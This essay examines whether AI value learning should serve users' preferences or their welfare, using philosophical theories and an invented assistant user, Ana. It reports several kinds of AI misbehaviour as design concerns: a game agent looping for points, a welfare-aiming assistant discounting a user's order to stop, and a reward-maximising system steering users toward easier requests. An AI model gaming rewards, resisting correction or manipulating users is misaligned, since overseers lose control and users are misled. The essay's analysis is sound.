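# Following users' preferences or tracking their welfare in AI value learning

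## Wants, needs and welfare: the ideas the choice rests on

Value learning means building AI systems that learn from people what to aim at, instead of pursuing a goal that a programmer fixed beforehand. A preference-following system aims at what its users want, as shown by their choices, words or ratings. A welfare-tracking system aims at what is good for them, whether or not they want it. The two targets often coincide. Someone who asks the way to the station, for example, wants to get there and is better off for getting there. But people also want things that harm them, and fail to want things they would be badly off without, and in those cases a designer has to know which target the system serves. In 1984, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt sorted needs by whether they rest on a desire, a distinction that helps a designer see what a request reveals about a user's goals and what it leaves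 out.

### How a system learns from people

Designers turn to people for evidence because it is hard to fix a goal in advance. Someone would have to write a reward function, a rule that gives every course of behaviour a number, higher for better. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat even a hand-written reward function as only evidence of what its author meant. Other evidence comes from people when they choose among options, give instructions, show a robot how to do a task, push its arm away or switch it off. Jeon and colleagues interpret all of these as choices. Someone who hits the off switch could have left the robot alone, so the robot can infer that she ranked its stopping above whatever it was about to do. An instruction is a choice from among the things the speaker could have said. Nobody observes the set of alternatives, so the designer has to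 guess it, and a wrong guess can make the inference wrong.

The usual model of such choices allows for mistakes. If a person picks between options A and B, with rewards r(A) and r(B), the chance that she picks A is

P(A) = exp(β·r(A)) / (exp(β·r(A)) + exp(β·r(B)))

where β measures how reliably she picks the better option. Take made-up rewards of 2 for A and 1 for B. With β at 0 she picks at random, with β at 1 she picks A about 73% of the time, and with β at 3 about 95%. A learning system runs the calculation backwards: it starts from the picks and gives more weight to the reward functions that make those picks likely. Nothing in the formula settles what the reward stands for. It is whatever number best accounts for the choosing, and a person may choose what she craves, what she thinks proper, or what will do her good.

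The reward can also be a vector, with a separate component for each value. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such a vector and gives each person her own weights for the values. In one of its test cases, choosing a route through a road network inspired by Shanghai's, correlations among the values make the weights harder to learn. If the quick route is usually also the comfortable one, a driver's choice of it does not show whether she cares about speed or comfort.

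The best-known form of value learning for language models is training on ratings, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A language model first learns to predict how a text continues, which isn't enough to make it a useful or safe assistant. Developers therefore have the model write two responses to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. The developers fit a reward function to many such picks, then adjust the model so that its responses score highly. A later variant, direct preference optimisation, uses the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward function. The rater is often not the user, and may not be a person. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, describe a shift towards using other language models as raters. They also quote the developers of an early model trained on ratings, based on GPT-3, who conceded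 that it followed the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labellers and researchers.

Researchers in this field seldom ask whether preferences are the right thing to learn. Of 94 papers on value alignment that Smart and colleagues read, 82% use preferences as a stand-in for values, and 79% neither define nor describe what they mean by values. The sample favours such papers because the team collected work that cites four founding papers, most of which are about training from human feedback. It also stops in 2024. Within that line of research, the findings fit what Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call the preferentist approach, which assumes that preferences represent human values well enough and that an AI system aligned with them will therefore behave as it should.

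### Preference, welfare and need

A preference is a comparison. A person prefers one thing to another, and there are several ways to find out which.

A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what a person chooses. On the simplest rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences sets out, a person ranks X at least as high as Y if she ever picks X when Y is also on offer. The same entry gives a counterexample. Erna, a dinner guest, declines the last apple in the fruit basket, though she would have taken it if there had also been an orange. She picks nothing over the apple in one case and the apple over nothing in the other, so the rule implies that she is indifferent between them. In fact, she isn't indifferent and declined the last apple to be polite.

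Fanciullo, in *On Sense and Preference*, discusses a related case from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. Jill would like wine with dinner but drinks water because she promised her husband to stay sober. She prefers the wine in the sense that it attracts her, but prefers the water in the sense that she is disposed to drink it once her promise is taken into account. Fanciullo calls the first a genuine preference and the second a behavioural one, and argues that choice is closely tied only to behavioural preferences and welfare only to genuine ones. If that is right, a system that observes Jill's choice learns what she will do but little about what would be good for her.

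A stated preference is what a person says they prefer when asked. Asking can reveal preferences that observing behavior cannot, because people have preferences among things they will never get to choose between, such as which prize to win in a lottery. But what people say they prefer often differs from what they do. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, traces the study of this gap to psychological work of the 1930s. Neither what people say nor what they do automatically shows their true preference. For example, circumstances may keep people from acting on preferences they sincerely state.

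An informed preference is what a person would want if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned clearly. The philosopher Richard Arneson adds that she must deliberate thoroughly and be in a calm mood. In practice, nobody has an easy way to work out a person's informed preferences from her actual preferences and circumstances.

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a person's life goes for that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* points out that giving money to charity may be morally good, but that this leaves open whether it is good for the giver. A need is something a person must have to achieve some end or to avoid harm.

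Satisfying a want, meeting a need and improving welfare can each occur without the others. A father may rationally prefer to fall ill himself rather than see his daughter ill, but satisfying that preference makes him worse off and meets none of his needs. A commuter who hears a good busker on the platform has a better morning, though she neither wanted music beforehand nor needed it. (Some philosophers would add that the music benefits her only if she wants it to continue once she hears it.) A thief who believes that a vault has one lock, when it has two, needs a second key. He doesn't want the key because he doesn't know it exists, and having it would only help put him in prison. More commonly, small children refuse food they need, and adults want many things they could do without.

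### Three theories of welfare

Philosophers mostly explain what makes a life go well for someone in one of three ways, a division that Derek Parfit made standard in 1984. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for a more expansive classification, but the standard one is enough to show why it is hard to choose a target for an AI system.

According to hedonism, well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured a pleasure by its duration and intensity. This awkwardly implies that an oyster's faint contentment, if it lasted long enough, would be better than eighty years of a rich human life. John Stuart Mill answered that some pleasures are of higher quality than others, though it is doubtful whether a hedonist can say so. Robert Nozick raised a weightier objection. He imagined a machine that gives a person any experience she values, such as writing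 a great novel, for the rest of her life and without her knowing. If only pleasant experience counts, she should plug in, but Nozick thought this would be a big mistake. Hedonists can reply that distrusting the machine is a useful habit, because people who pursue pleasure directly tend to get less of it.

Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. This explains what is wrong with the would-be novelist's life in the experience machine, since she wanted to write a novel and has not written one. Desire theorists must still decide which desires count. If only present desires count, a furious boy who wants to shoot himself to spite his mother would do best to fire. Adding up satisfied desires over a whole life fails on Derek Parfit's case of a freely available drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving for itself every morning.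 Taking it up would satisfy thousands of desires and, it seems, bring no benefit. A theorist can reply by giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole, since most people don't want a life of addiction. But a monk who has lived in a monastery since childhood may want to stay only because he has no conception of any other life. Informed-desire theorists therefore hold that the best life is the one a person would want if she knew all the facts. John Rawls's example of a brilliant mathematician is a problem even for this version, because she knows her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that counting grass is best for her, and others think her case refutes the theory.

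On an objective list theory, certain things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good even for a person who neither enjoys nor wants them. Perfectionists put these goods on the list because they develop human nature, while other theorists include a good because it satisfies a basic need. The standard objection is that such theories are élitist, since they count things as good for people who disagree. One reply is a hybrid theory, on which the listed goods count only when the person also enjoys or wants them. Another is to add autonomy, meaning living by one's own judgment, to the list. A theory of what is good for someone does not by itself justify imposing it on them, so a philosopher can hold a very demanding list and still oppose all paternalist interference.

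Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, count the divergence of preference and well-being among the limitations of training on ratings, and one of their examples is that users might prefer flattery to truth. How serious this is depends on the theory of welfare. An objective list theorist who counts knowledge as a good will hold that the user loses something by being flattered, even if she knowingly chooses it. For a hedonist, it depends on how the flattery makes her feel over the years. An informed-desire theorist will hold that the flattery is bad for her if she would not want it once she understood what it was, and that otherwise it may be harmless.

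So on an informed desire theory, a system that followed informed preferences would do nearly the same things as one that tracked welfare. They would differ for two reasons. First, the father might still wish to be ill in his daughter's place however much he knew, and satisfying that wish would still not be good for him. Second, on a desire theory, satisfying a desire benefits someone only if she actually has it. Suppose someone would love opera if she knew more about it but has no wish to go. A ticket gives her nothing she wants, and anyone who insists that it benefits her has adopted an objective list theory and is using desires only as evidence of what belongs on the list.

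The dispute over the target is therefore partly a dispute about welfare, which data on users will not resolve. The rest can be addressed without deciding which theory of welfare is right. People miscalculate, act on false beliefs and give in to temptation, so on any of the three theories, a system that simply copies their revealed preferences will sometimes leave them worse off.

### A needs X for Y

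A need, unlike a bare preference or a level of welfare, includes an end. If Mary needs a hat, we can ask what for, and the answer might be to avoid sunburn. The full form is "A needs X for Y", where A is a person, X is a thing, and Y is the end for which she must have it. Whether X is necessary for Y is a question of fact that does not depend on whether Y is good. An arsonist needs a match to start a fire, but that need gives nobody a reason to hand him one.

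Philosophers disagree about how widely this form applies. Brian Barry held that every claim of need has a further end behind it, so need has no force of its own and the only interesting questions concern the ends. David Wiggins objected that some claims leave no further end to ask about. Someone who hears that a baby needs its nappy changed and replies "What for?" has not understood what a baby is. Wiggins argued that in such cases the meaning of "need" already fixes the purpose, because these are things a person must have to avoid harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* sets out this exchange and explains why it matters. If Barry is right, a need is only as important as the end it serves, but if Wiggins is right, some needs give others a reason to help as soon as they know of them. On either view, someone building an assistant has reason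 to attend to Y, which users often leave unsaid. Frankfurt also starts from Y when he sorts needs by whether they would exist if nobody desired anything.

The thing needed can also be more or less general. Everyone may need recreation, but one person gets it from music and another only from walking in the mountains. Philosophers call a particular thing that meets a general need a satisfier. Bread, for example, is a satisfier of the need for food. In everyday speech, people often call the satisfier the need, even when something else would work just as well.

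### Ana's three requests

Ana is an invented user, and all the numbers in her examples are made up. An AI assistant manages her travel and her devices. She tells it she needs a seat on the 6:40 train. Another time, she says she needs a video app unblocked, though she had earlier asked the assistant to keep it blocked. She also asks for a packing list for a ten-day trek, without mentioning that she depends on insulin.

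## Choosing what the system should serve

Whoever builds Ana's assistant has more than two targets to choose from. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists six: the user's instructions, her intentions, her revealed preferences, the preferences she would have if she were informed and rational, her interests, and moral values. The first four are ways of following what she wants. A system that serves her interests tracks her welfare, and one that serves moral values may sometimes have to put other people ahead of her.

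### Six possible targets

A system that serves instructions does exactly what the user says. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and it did, including his food. Developers trained an artificial agent to maximise its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, and it went round in circles collecting points without finishing the race. An equally literal assistant might book Ana on the 6:40 in first class at ten times the usual fare. Researchers broadly agree that they don't want systems like this.

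Serving a user's intentions means working out what she meant, which takes a good grasp of language and custom and usually some knowledge of her preferences. It also leaves gaps, because a system that works faster than anyone can direct it will keep encountering situations the user has formed no intention about. And people sometimes intend foolish or harmful things. When Ana asks for her video app back, she means what she says, so an assistant that serves her intentions unblocks it.

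If the system serves revealed preferences instead, it can watch what she does and act without waiting to hear from her. The data are plentiful, but many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Someone who always picks tea over coffee may like tea better and choose well, or like coffee better and choose badly every time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that even a bias towards simpler explanations does not rule out the second reading. Behaviour also reveals little about situations that seldom arise. Ana has probably never run out of insulin on a mountain, so her past choices don't show how much she would give up to avoid it. Even correctly inferred preferences may be ones that a designer should hesitate to serve, because people want things that harm them, and some want to control or hurt others.

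Informed preferences leave out errors that come from ignorance and bad reasoning, but nobody can observe these preferences, so the designer has to decide which corrections to make. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes how some economists discard choices made under "ancillary conditions" such as addiction, and some philosophers "launder" preferences to remove biases. A ranking of options doesn't show which conditions are ancillary or how much information is enough. Deciding that requires a view about what is good for people, even if the designer chose informed preferences to avoid taking one. The corrections also don't always help. As Gabriel notes, following Hume, a person can have all the facts, reason perfectly and still want to harm herself. Some philosophers reply that reason also rules out worthless ends, but they disagree about which ends those are.

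A user's interests are what is objectively good for her, such as health, security, friendship, education and autonomy. Gabriel thinks that people disagree less about these than about which ends are rational, and that a system serving interests would not help anyone harm herself. He seems right about what belongs on the list, but it is less clear that people agree on how to weigh the items, and most everyday conflicts are about weighing them. Ana loses sleep when she spends the evening watching videos, but she enjoys them, and both sleep and pleasure are plausibly good for her. Serving only the user's interests also leaves out other people's claims. Stealing may be in someone's interest, but an assistant should not help with it.

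Gabriel favours moral values as the target, partly because they can combine the other targets. Mill's harm principle, for example, leaves people free to act as they wish unless they harm someone else, so a system built on it would follow its user's directions up to that limit. The designer must still decide which principles to use and who may choose them. Gabriel proposes looking for a fair procedure by which people who disagree about morality could settle on principles for AI, rather than for the one true moral theory. Designers cannot settle these questions with data, because people may be mistaken in what they choose and believe, and someone has to decide whose behaviour the system should learn from.

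### The case for following preferences

The most familiar argument for following preferences is that people usually know their own lives best. Mill argued in *On Liberty* that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, and that outsiders who interfere in someone's private affairs will probably get it wrong. Ana, for example, may want the 6:40 because a friend will be on it, and nobody could learn that from a timetable.

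A made-up calculation shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose that 95 of every 100 things Ana asks for are sensible and 5 are mistakes, and that the assistant classifies each kind correctly 80% of the time. If it overruled her whenever it judged her mistaken, it would stop 4 of the 5 mistakes and 19 of the 95 sensible requests. More than four in five of its interventions would be wrong, even though it judges most requests correctly. But if each mistake did ten times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, overruling her would prevent 40 units of harm and cause 19. Even then, asking her would usually be better, since a question can catch the same mistakes and takes only a moment of her time when she was right.

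People also have a right to run their own lives, even if they run them badly. If Ana stays up watching videos and regrets it, she was still entitled to spend her evening that way. An assistant that controls her travel and her devices has far more power over her day than a disapproving friend does. The right does not cover requests that harm others, and its force is less clear when the user isn't choosing freely. Within those limits, the assistant isn't justified in making Ana's choices for her just because it would make better ones.

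People disagree about what makes a life good, which is a further reason to follow their preferences. Ana's doctor, sister and priest may each have a different idea of how she should live, and she can listen to all of them and make up her own mind. If one company's assistant served hundreds of millions of people according to a single account of well-being, it would press that account on all of them. Following preferences isn't neutral either. Laukkonen and colleagues observe that a model that refuses to help with a bomb but may help optimise a factory farm already embodies a judgement about values. But a system that mostly does what its users ask embodies fewer such judgements than one that pursues their good directly.

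For engineers, the most important argument is about whether users can correct the system's mistakes. Suppose the assistant misjudges what Ana needs, and she tells it to stop. If it aims to do what she wants, her objection is strong evidence that it has made a mistake. But if it aims at her welfare and has already concluded that she is a poor judge of it, it may take the objection as further evidence of her poor judgment. It would then discount much of the evidence that could expose its mistake, because that evidence has to come from her. A system that serves informed preferences can fail in the same way, by concluding that a better-informed Ana would not have told it to stop. The designer can add a rule that the assistant must always obey an order to stop, but that rule puts Ana's actual wishes first, at least on that point.

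### The case for tracking welfare

A preference can rest on a false belief. Suppose Ana wants the 6:40 train because she thinks it connects with her flight, but the timetable has changed and it no longer does. A seat on that train does her no good. This counts against following her words or her past choices, but it doesn't show that the assistant should track her welfare, because she would prefer another train if she knew about the change. To support tracking welfare instead of informed preferences, we need cases in which people would still prefer what is worse for them even with better information.

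Adaptive preferences are such a case. The economist Amartya Sen observed that people who have lived with misfortune and little hope may accept deprivation more easily than people who grew up in better circumstances, because they have got used to having less. A job-search system, for example, might have a user who has been refused so often that she now applies only for badly paid work. The system learns from her applications and shows her more of the same. Telling her about better jobs may change nothing, since she may already know about them and have stopped wanting them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that when preferences adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings, the new ones are no better informed than the old, so a designer cannot decide which to serve by asking which are better informed.

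But not every adaptation is a loss. Someone who goes blind may give up painting and come to love music, and it would be insulting to treat her new preference as damage. A designer needs some view of what a person could reasonably have had, and what is worth having, to distinguish her case from the job-seeker's. Adaptive preferences therefore support welfare-tracking, but they require the designer to make the kind of judgement that defenders of preference-following distrust. A modest response is to keep showing the job-seeker some better-paid vacancies alongside the ones she asked for.

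### When the system has produced the preference

An AI system can also change the preferences it is supposed to serve. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, points out that a system responding to people can also make recommendations, persuade them and rearrange their options, and so become very good at satisfying wants it helped create. Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, argues that recommendation algorithms influence who people are as well as what they do.

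This can happen without anyone intending it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a system that adds up its rewards across all the situations it works in. Such a system has an incentive to move people into situations where rewards are easier to earn, for instance by persuading them to give it simpler instructions. If Ana's assistant earned a point for each request it fulfilled, and the 6:40 often sold out while videos were always available, it would score higher the more often she asked for videos.

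Ruan holds that satisfying an induced preference is not the same as the flourishing that comes with a commitment a person has thought about, endorses and can revise. A related argument is that a person's choice is weaker evidence of what benefits them when a system has induced it. Suppose an app has a 50% chance of benefiting Ana. If she chooses 80% of the apps that would benefit her and 20% of those that wouldn't, her choosing this one raises that chance to 80%. But if a system can get her to choose 90% of the apps it promotes, whether or not they are good for her, her choosing this one after the system promotes it leaves the chance at 50%, because she was equally likely to choose it whether or not it would benefit her.

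One objection is that parents and teachers induce preferences all the time. A child who learns to love the piano because her teacher made her practise has gained something, and few adults have any preference that nobody influenced. The argument can allow for this, because influence weakens a preference as evidence of benefit only when the influence would have been the same whether or not it did the person good. A good teacher would stop if the lessons were making the pupil miserable, so the preference that survives is some evidence of benefit. A system that promotes whatever keeps people watching has no such check.

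On the simplest desire theory, satisfying a desire is itself a benefit, so no further evidence of benefit is needed, and a system that created cravings and satisfied them would be improving people's lives. Parfit's drug example is a reason to reject that version. On more careful versions, satisfying an induced desire isn't enough to show that the person benefited, so other evidence is still needed.

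The calculation left the chance of benefit at 50%, so it doesn't show that induced preferences are bad for people. But the designer can't use them as evidence of benefit and has to look for other evidence.

This problem is most pressing in recommender systems, which select the videos, posts and products that billions of people see. Their usual defence is that they estimate what users prefer and so recommend things that are good for them. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue that this defence fails because it treats satisfying preferences as the measure of welfare, while researchers in the field have no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related. These researchers rely instead on economic theories that decades of behavioural science and philosophy have contradicted. Khosrowi and Beck therefore question whether recommender systems have genuine information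 about the preferences that matter for welfare. Fanciullo's distinction between genuine and behavioural preferences is the kind of account the field lacks. Khosrowi and Beck's conclusion concerns how recommenders are justified, so a given recommender may still do its users good.

According to *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), the dominant tests of recommender systems use measures such as click-through rate, which treat what users do as the truth about whether they are satisfied. An engineer who relies on such measures cannot tell when users click on things that don't satisfy them.

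### Norms that fit a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning an AI system with the norms that suit its social role, rather than with either a user's preferences or her welfare. They reach this position by arguing against the four theses that make up the preferentist approach.

The most basic thesis is that people act, at least roughly, to satisfy their preferences as fully as possible, and that a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, can represent those preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that human errors follow patterns, such as an exaggerated fear of losses, so a model that treats them as random noise will infer the wrong preferences. People also can't always rank their options. Someone who must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a secure country without political freedom may prefer neither, without thinking them equally good.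 Finally, a number records how much someone prefers an option but not why, and a system would need to know why to predict what she would endorse in a new situation.

They also deny that rational agents must maximise expected utility, meaning the utility of each possible outcome weighted by its probability, and that designers should build AI systems to do so. The standard argument that rational agents must maximise it is that others can exploit anyone who doesn't. Suppose Ana cannot rank holidays A and B. She might swap A for B, then B for a slightly worse version of A, and end up worse off than when she started. But she can protect herself by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Expected utility theory also covers only how to pursue her preferences, not which ones are worth pursuing.

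The thesis most relevant to Ana's assistant is that a system aligned with one person should satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that this instruction is incomplete, because preferences vary with context, change over the years and depend on the people around us. Ana wanted the video app blocked and now wants it unblocked, and the thesis does not determine which preference the assistant should satisfy. The remaining thesis is that a system serving many people should add up their preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that there is no agreed way to compare the strength of different people's preferences, and that adding them up can do harm. For example, if most raters overlook a kind of abuse, a system that learns from them will overlook it too.

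They say they cover too much ground to argue decisively for any single point. They also accept preference-based methods for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning travel, where people readily trade cost against quality or time against comfort. Booking Ana's train is this kind of task.

Researchers rely heavily on the approach they criticise. Of the 94 papers that Smart and colleagues reviewed, 87% use utility maximisation, 9% base values on principles, and 91% do not say whose values an AI system should follow. At least two people classified each paper. They agreed 84% of the time about utility maximisation but only 51% of the time about whether a paper treats values as fixed or changing, so the finding that 53% treat them as fixed deserves little weight. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), another review, covered 172 papers and found that their definitions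 of value alignment are diverse and often shallow, and that some papers give none.

It does not follow that most researchers hold the four theses. As Smart and colleagues point out, utility maximisation is built into training on ratings, so anyone who uses the standard tools will count as using it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further, arguing that people misdescribe what such training does. Developers ask raters how well a response follows the instructions, or whether it is truthful or harmful, so raters mostly apply a standard for good assistance rather than report what they would personally enjoy as users. On this account, developers already align their models with norms for the role of an assistant, and the preferences they collect are only evidence of what those norms require.

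A general-purpose system has the role of an assistant, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues sketch what a good assistant would do. It would not assume that it knows what the user wants, or that what she wants in one context carries over to another. When her options are hard to compare, it would help her make an informed choice without deciding for her. It would recognise that her values can take priority over her immediate requests, while leaving her free to change them. It would also respect other people. If a user wanted to hurt someone in anger, it might try to dissuade her and might refuse to help.

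For narrow roles, this often settles the choice between preferences and welfare. Even without a theory of welfare, it is clear that a booking agent should find the seat the customer asked for at a fair price, without trying to change her sleeping habits. The role of a general assistant is much less definite. If Ana's request for the video app conflicts with something she values, the norm that values can take priority favours keeping the block, while the norm that an assistant should respect her autonomy favours lifting it. Ranking these norms requires deciding how far an assistant should look after its user, which is the original question again. Human roles differ on this point. A nurse may press a patient to eat, for example, but a waiter may not do the same to a customer. AI assistants lack the long traditions that nurses and waiters have.

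Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that they have no definitive list of norms, and want everyone with a stake in these systems to negotiate them. Where people have not agreed, designers could use norms that people would agree to. This postpones the choice, but it is useful because a general norm can be published, which would let Ana read it beforehand and complain if the assistant breaks it. She can't do that when an engineer privately guesses what is good for her, case by case. AI companies already publish rules of this kind for their models, though hardly through the open negotiation that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have in mind.

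### Guidance the user has chosen

Laukkonen and colleagues, a group that includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, propose Positive Alignment, in which AI systems remain safe and also actively support human and ecological flourishing. They argue that most alignment research aims to prevent harm, and that a system can satisfy every safety rule and still serve people badly. They compare a good assistant to a doctor or a lawyer, whose clients come for better judgement than their own but keep the final decision.

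The proposal treats pleasure, satisfied desires, objective goods and virtues as parts of flourishing that affect one another, rather than choosing a single theory of welfare. This makes it acceptable to more people, but it gives little help when the parts conflict. To address the danger of paternalism, the proposal distinguishes "consented guidance", where the user authorises the system to help her bring her immediate actions into line with her deeper goals, from "technocratic imposition", where someone else sets those goals for her. A user who wants a system that simply follows instructions should be able to have one.

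On this proposal, the system tracks welfare because the user has asked it to, which answers much of the worry about her right to run her own life. But the system is still following a preference, her preference about how it should treat her other preferences, so any doubt about preferences can apply to that one too. A user may agree to guidance without understanding it, or because the system talked her into it. She may also withdraw her consent just when the guidance would matter most. Ana consented to guidance of this kind when she asked for the block on her video app, and her later request looks like a withdrawal. The distinction between consent and imposition doesn't show whether the assistant should grant that request.

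### What should move a designer

A designer can choose different targets for different requests. The choice should usually depend first on how bad a mistake would be and whether the user could undo it. For example, the wrong seat on a train is a nuisance, but a forgotten medicine can kill. As the calculation about Ana showed, a large enough difference in harm can justify overruling her even if the system has a poor record of judging when she is wrong.

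The choice also depends on what the system and the user each know. An assistant may well know more than Ana about timetables, drug storage or mountain weather, and when her request depends on such facts, it has good reason to consider more than her literal words. But she knows more about what her plans mean to her. The case for tracking her welfare is strongest when nearly everyone accepts the good at stake, such as staying alive, and weakest when people reasonably differ, as they do about how to spend an evening.

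How a user came to want something should affect how much weight her preference gets. If the system promoted what she now wants, or the system's owner profits when she wants it, her choice is weak evidence that it benefits her. This is awkward for companies, because they should then put the least trust in the data that makes them look best.

Finally, a designer should ask whether the system can measure welfare any better than it can measure preference. An assistant that aimed at Ana's well-being would in practice aim at a proxy, such as her answers to a weekly question about how satisfied she is. It could raise that score by improving her life or by lowering her expectations, which would create an adaptive preference. If the only available measure of welfare is that poor, following her considered requests may do more for her welfare than trying to optimize it directly.

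These considerations support the same answer for two of Ana's requests. The assistant should book the 6:40, perhaps after checking that it still runs. It should put insulin on the packing list, because the harm of leaving it out is grave, the extra line is no trouble to her, and she would want it there. The video app is harder. The harm is probably modest, people disagree about how much it matters, and Ana herself asked for the block. She may have changed her mind about the app or may be giving in to it, and her request would read the same either way.

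## Sorting a user's needs with Frankfurt's distinction

Ana tells her assistant that she needs a seat on the 6:40 and needs the video app back. She doesn't mention insulin, which she needs more than either. An assistant that relied on the word "need" would treat two ordinary wishes as urgent and overlook the insulin, without which she could die. Using Frankfurt's distinction, a designer can sort needs better by asking what each one depends on.

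### Why needs seem to outrank desires

Frankfurt begins *Necessity and Desire* (1984) with how people use the word "need". They use it to support a demand, establish an entitlement or change someone's priorities, and it often works. A train passenger who says she needs the aisle seat will probably get it sooner than one who says she would like it, because a claim of need tends to create a stronger sense of obligation.

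Frankfurt then warns against exaggerating the priority of needs over desires. It often makes sense, he says, for a person to give up something he needs, even very badly, for something he desires but doesn't need at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts James Griffin's example of scholars who must choose between a library extension and exercise equipment. The equipment would serve their health, which is plausibly a need, while the extension serves an aim that few people outside their profession share. If the scholars preferred the extension, it would be odd to insist on giving them the equipment, as an assistant that ranked every need above every desire would have to do.

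Only some needs have a stronger claim than desires do. Frankfurt identifies them by asking whether a need exists because of a desire and, if it does, whether the person controls that desire.

### Free, constrained and non-volitional needs

A free volitional need exists only because of a desire that the person could give up. A collector who wants to complete a set of stamps needs the missing stamp, and would stop needing it if he lost interest in the set. A constrained volitional need also exists because of a desire, but one the person cannot get rid of, such as an addict's desire for a drug. A non-volitional need doesn't depend on any desire. Frankfurt's example is a sick person's need for medicine.

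Frankfurt holds that a need has special moral force only if going without it harms the person, which he thinks is true of constrained and non-volitional needs but not of free ones. The reasoning seems to be that the collector can escape his loss by giving up the desire that produced it. The addict can't give up his desire, and the patient would stay ill whatever she stopped wanting.

A free volitional need therefore has no more force than the desire it serves. If one collector simply wants a certain stamp and another needs it to complete a set that he wants to complete, the second collector's claim to the stamp isn't any stronger. He can't complete the set without the stamp, but that doesn't make completing the set more important. If it did, people could strengthen their claim to anything by adopting a project that required it. Ana could turn her wish for a first-class seat into a need by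 deciding to write a review of first-class travel. Frankfurt says of someone in this position that "his need for it is his own concoction" (quoted in Fardell 2022, *Well-Being as Need Satisfaction*).

Free volitional needs can still matter a great deal, because the desires behind them can. A woman who needs a visa to join her fiancé abroad could in principle call off the engagement, but anyone helping her should take the visa seriously because of how much she wants to be with him. Her saying "need" instead of "want" gives them no further reason to do so.

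### Two questions for sorting a need

A designer can apply the distinction by first asking whether a user's need would remain if the desire went away. If it would, the need is non-volitional. If it wouldn't, the designer then asks whether the user could give up the desire. The need is free if she could and constrained if she couldn't.

Before sorting a need, it helps to check that it belongs to the subject of the sentence. *Needs, harms, and liberalism* (McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi, 2025) does this by replacing "needs to" with "has a need to", a test Shaw developed in earlier work. If a king has ordered Tom's death, it may be true that Tom needs to be executed, but Tom has no need to be executed. Similarly, a landlord who tells her assistant that a tenant needs to be out by Friday is reporting her own wish.

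Suppose Ana asks for a seat on the 6:40 train because it gets her to a meeting. She needs the seat only because she wants to attend, and she could decide to send her apologies instead, so her need is free. If she were taking the same train to hospital for treatment, the need behind her request would be non-volitional, though she might ask in exactly the same words. The assistant therefore has to know what the seat is for before it can sort the request.

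One difficulty is that almost any request seems to lead back to survival if one keeps asking what it is for. Ana needs the train for the meeting, the meeting for her job, the job for her rent, and the rent for shelter, which she would need whatever she wanted. But the chain holds only if each step is really necessary for the next. Missing one meeting hardly ever makes anyone lose her home, so the chain breaks well before it reaches shelter, though it might not if Ana were on a final warning at work.

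Ana's need for the video app is easy to sort on the first question, because she wouldn't need the app if she had no desire to watch. The second question is harder, because it's unclear whether she could give up that desire. She once asked for the block, which suggests that she had trouble controlling the desire, but people also block apps temporarily during a busy week. There are also cases between yes and no, since many desires take months of effort to lose. The assistant should be able to record that it doesn't know. If the software only allowed "free" or "constrained", an engineer's default setting would decide how Ana's desire was classified.

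Insulin passes the first question because Ana would need it even if she stopped caring about her health. McLeod and colleagues make the same point about a hunger striker, who can refuse food but cannot stop needing it. But Ana needs to pack insulin only because she wants to go on the trek. If she cancelled the trip, she would still need insulin at home but would no longer need to pack it. So the designer must specify which need and which desire the question is about.

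Some needs are hard to classify with this procedure. Suppose another user, a violinist, says that she needs a hotel room where she can practise. She would seem to have no use for such a room if she didn't want to play, so the need looks volitional. It also looks constrained, because she has played every day for thirty years and couldn't simply decide to stop wanting to. That puts her in the same category as the addict, though she thinks playing is what her life is about. The need may not even be volitional, since if she became depressed and lost all desire to play, her friends might well say that she needed to play more than ever.

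### When the favoured categories fail

The philosopher Gillian Brock objects that constrained and non-volitional needs don't always meet Frankfurt's own criteria for moral importance. Supporting examples are easy to construct. A man who can't rid himself of the desire to have the last word has a constrained volitional need for one more reply, but if the other person leaves the room, he is only irritated. Ana's need for sun to tan is non-volitional, because her skin needs it whatever she wants, but staying pale does her no harm.

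Frankfurt could answer that people really need something only if they would be harmed without it. The last word and the tan would then not be needs at all. But then the importance of a need depends on harm, and sorting needs by desire adds little.

Addiction is a harder case. An addict may suffer badly in withdrawal, so his need for the drug meets Frankfurt's criterion, yet supplying it may leave him worse off than refusing it. Deciding whether to meet the need requires comparing the two harms, but the criterion covers only the harm of going without.

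Brock's objection therefore seems right as a criticism of Frankfurt's moral claim. It is a weaker objection to the sorting procedure, because a designer can use the categories to find out what a request depends on without assuming that they also rank requests by importance. The assistant then has to estimate separately how much harm would come from meeting the need and from leaving it unmet.

### Does every need depend on an end?

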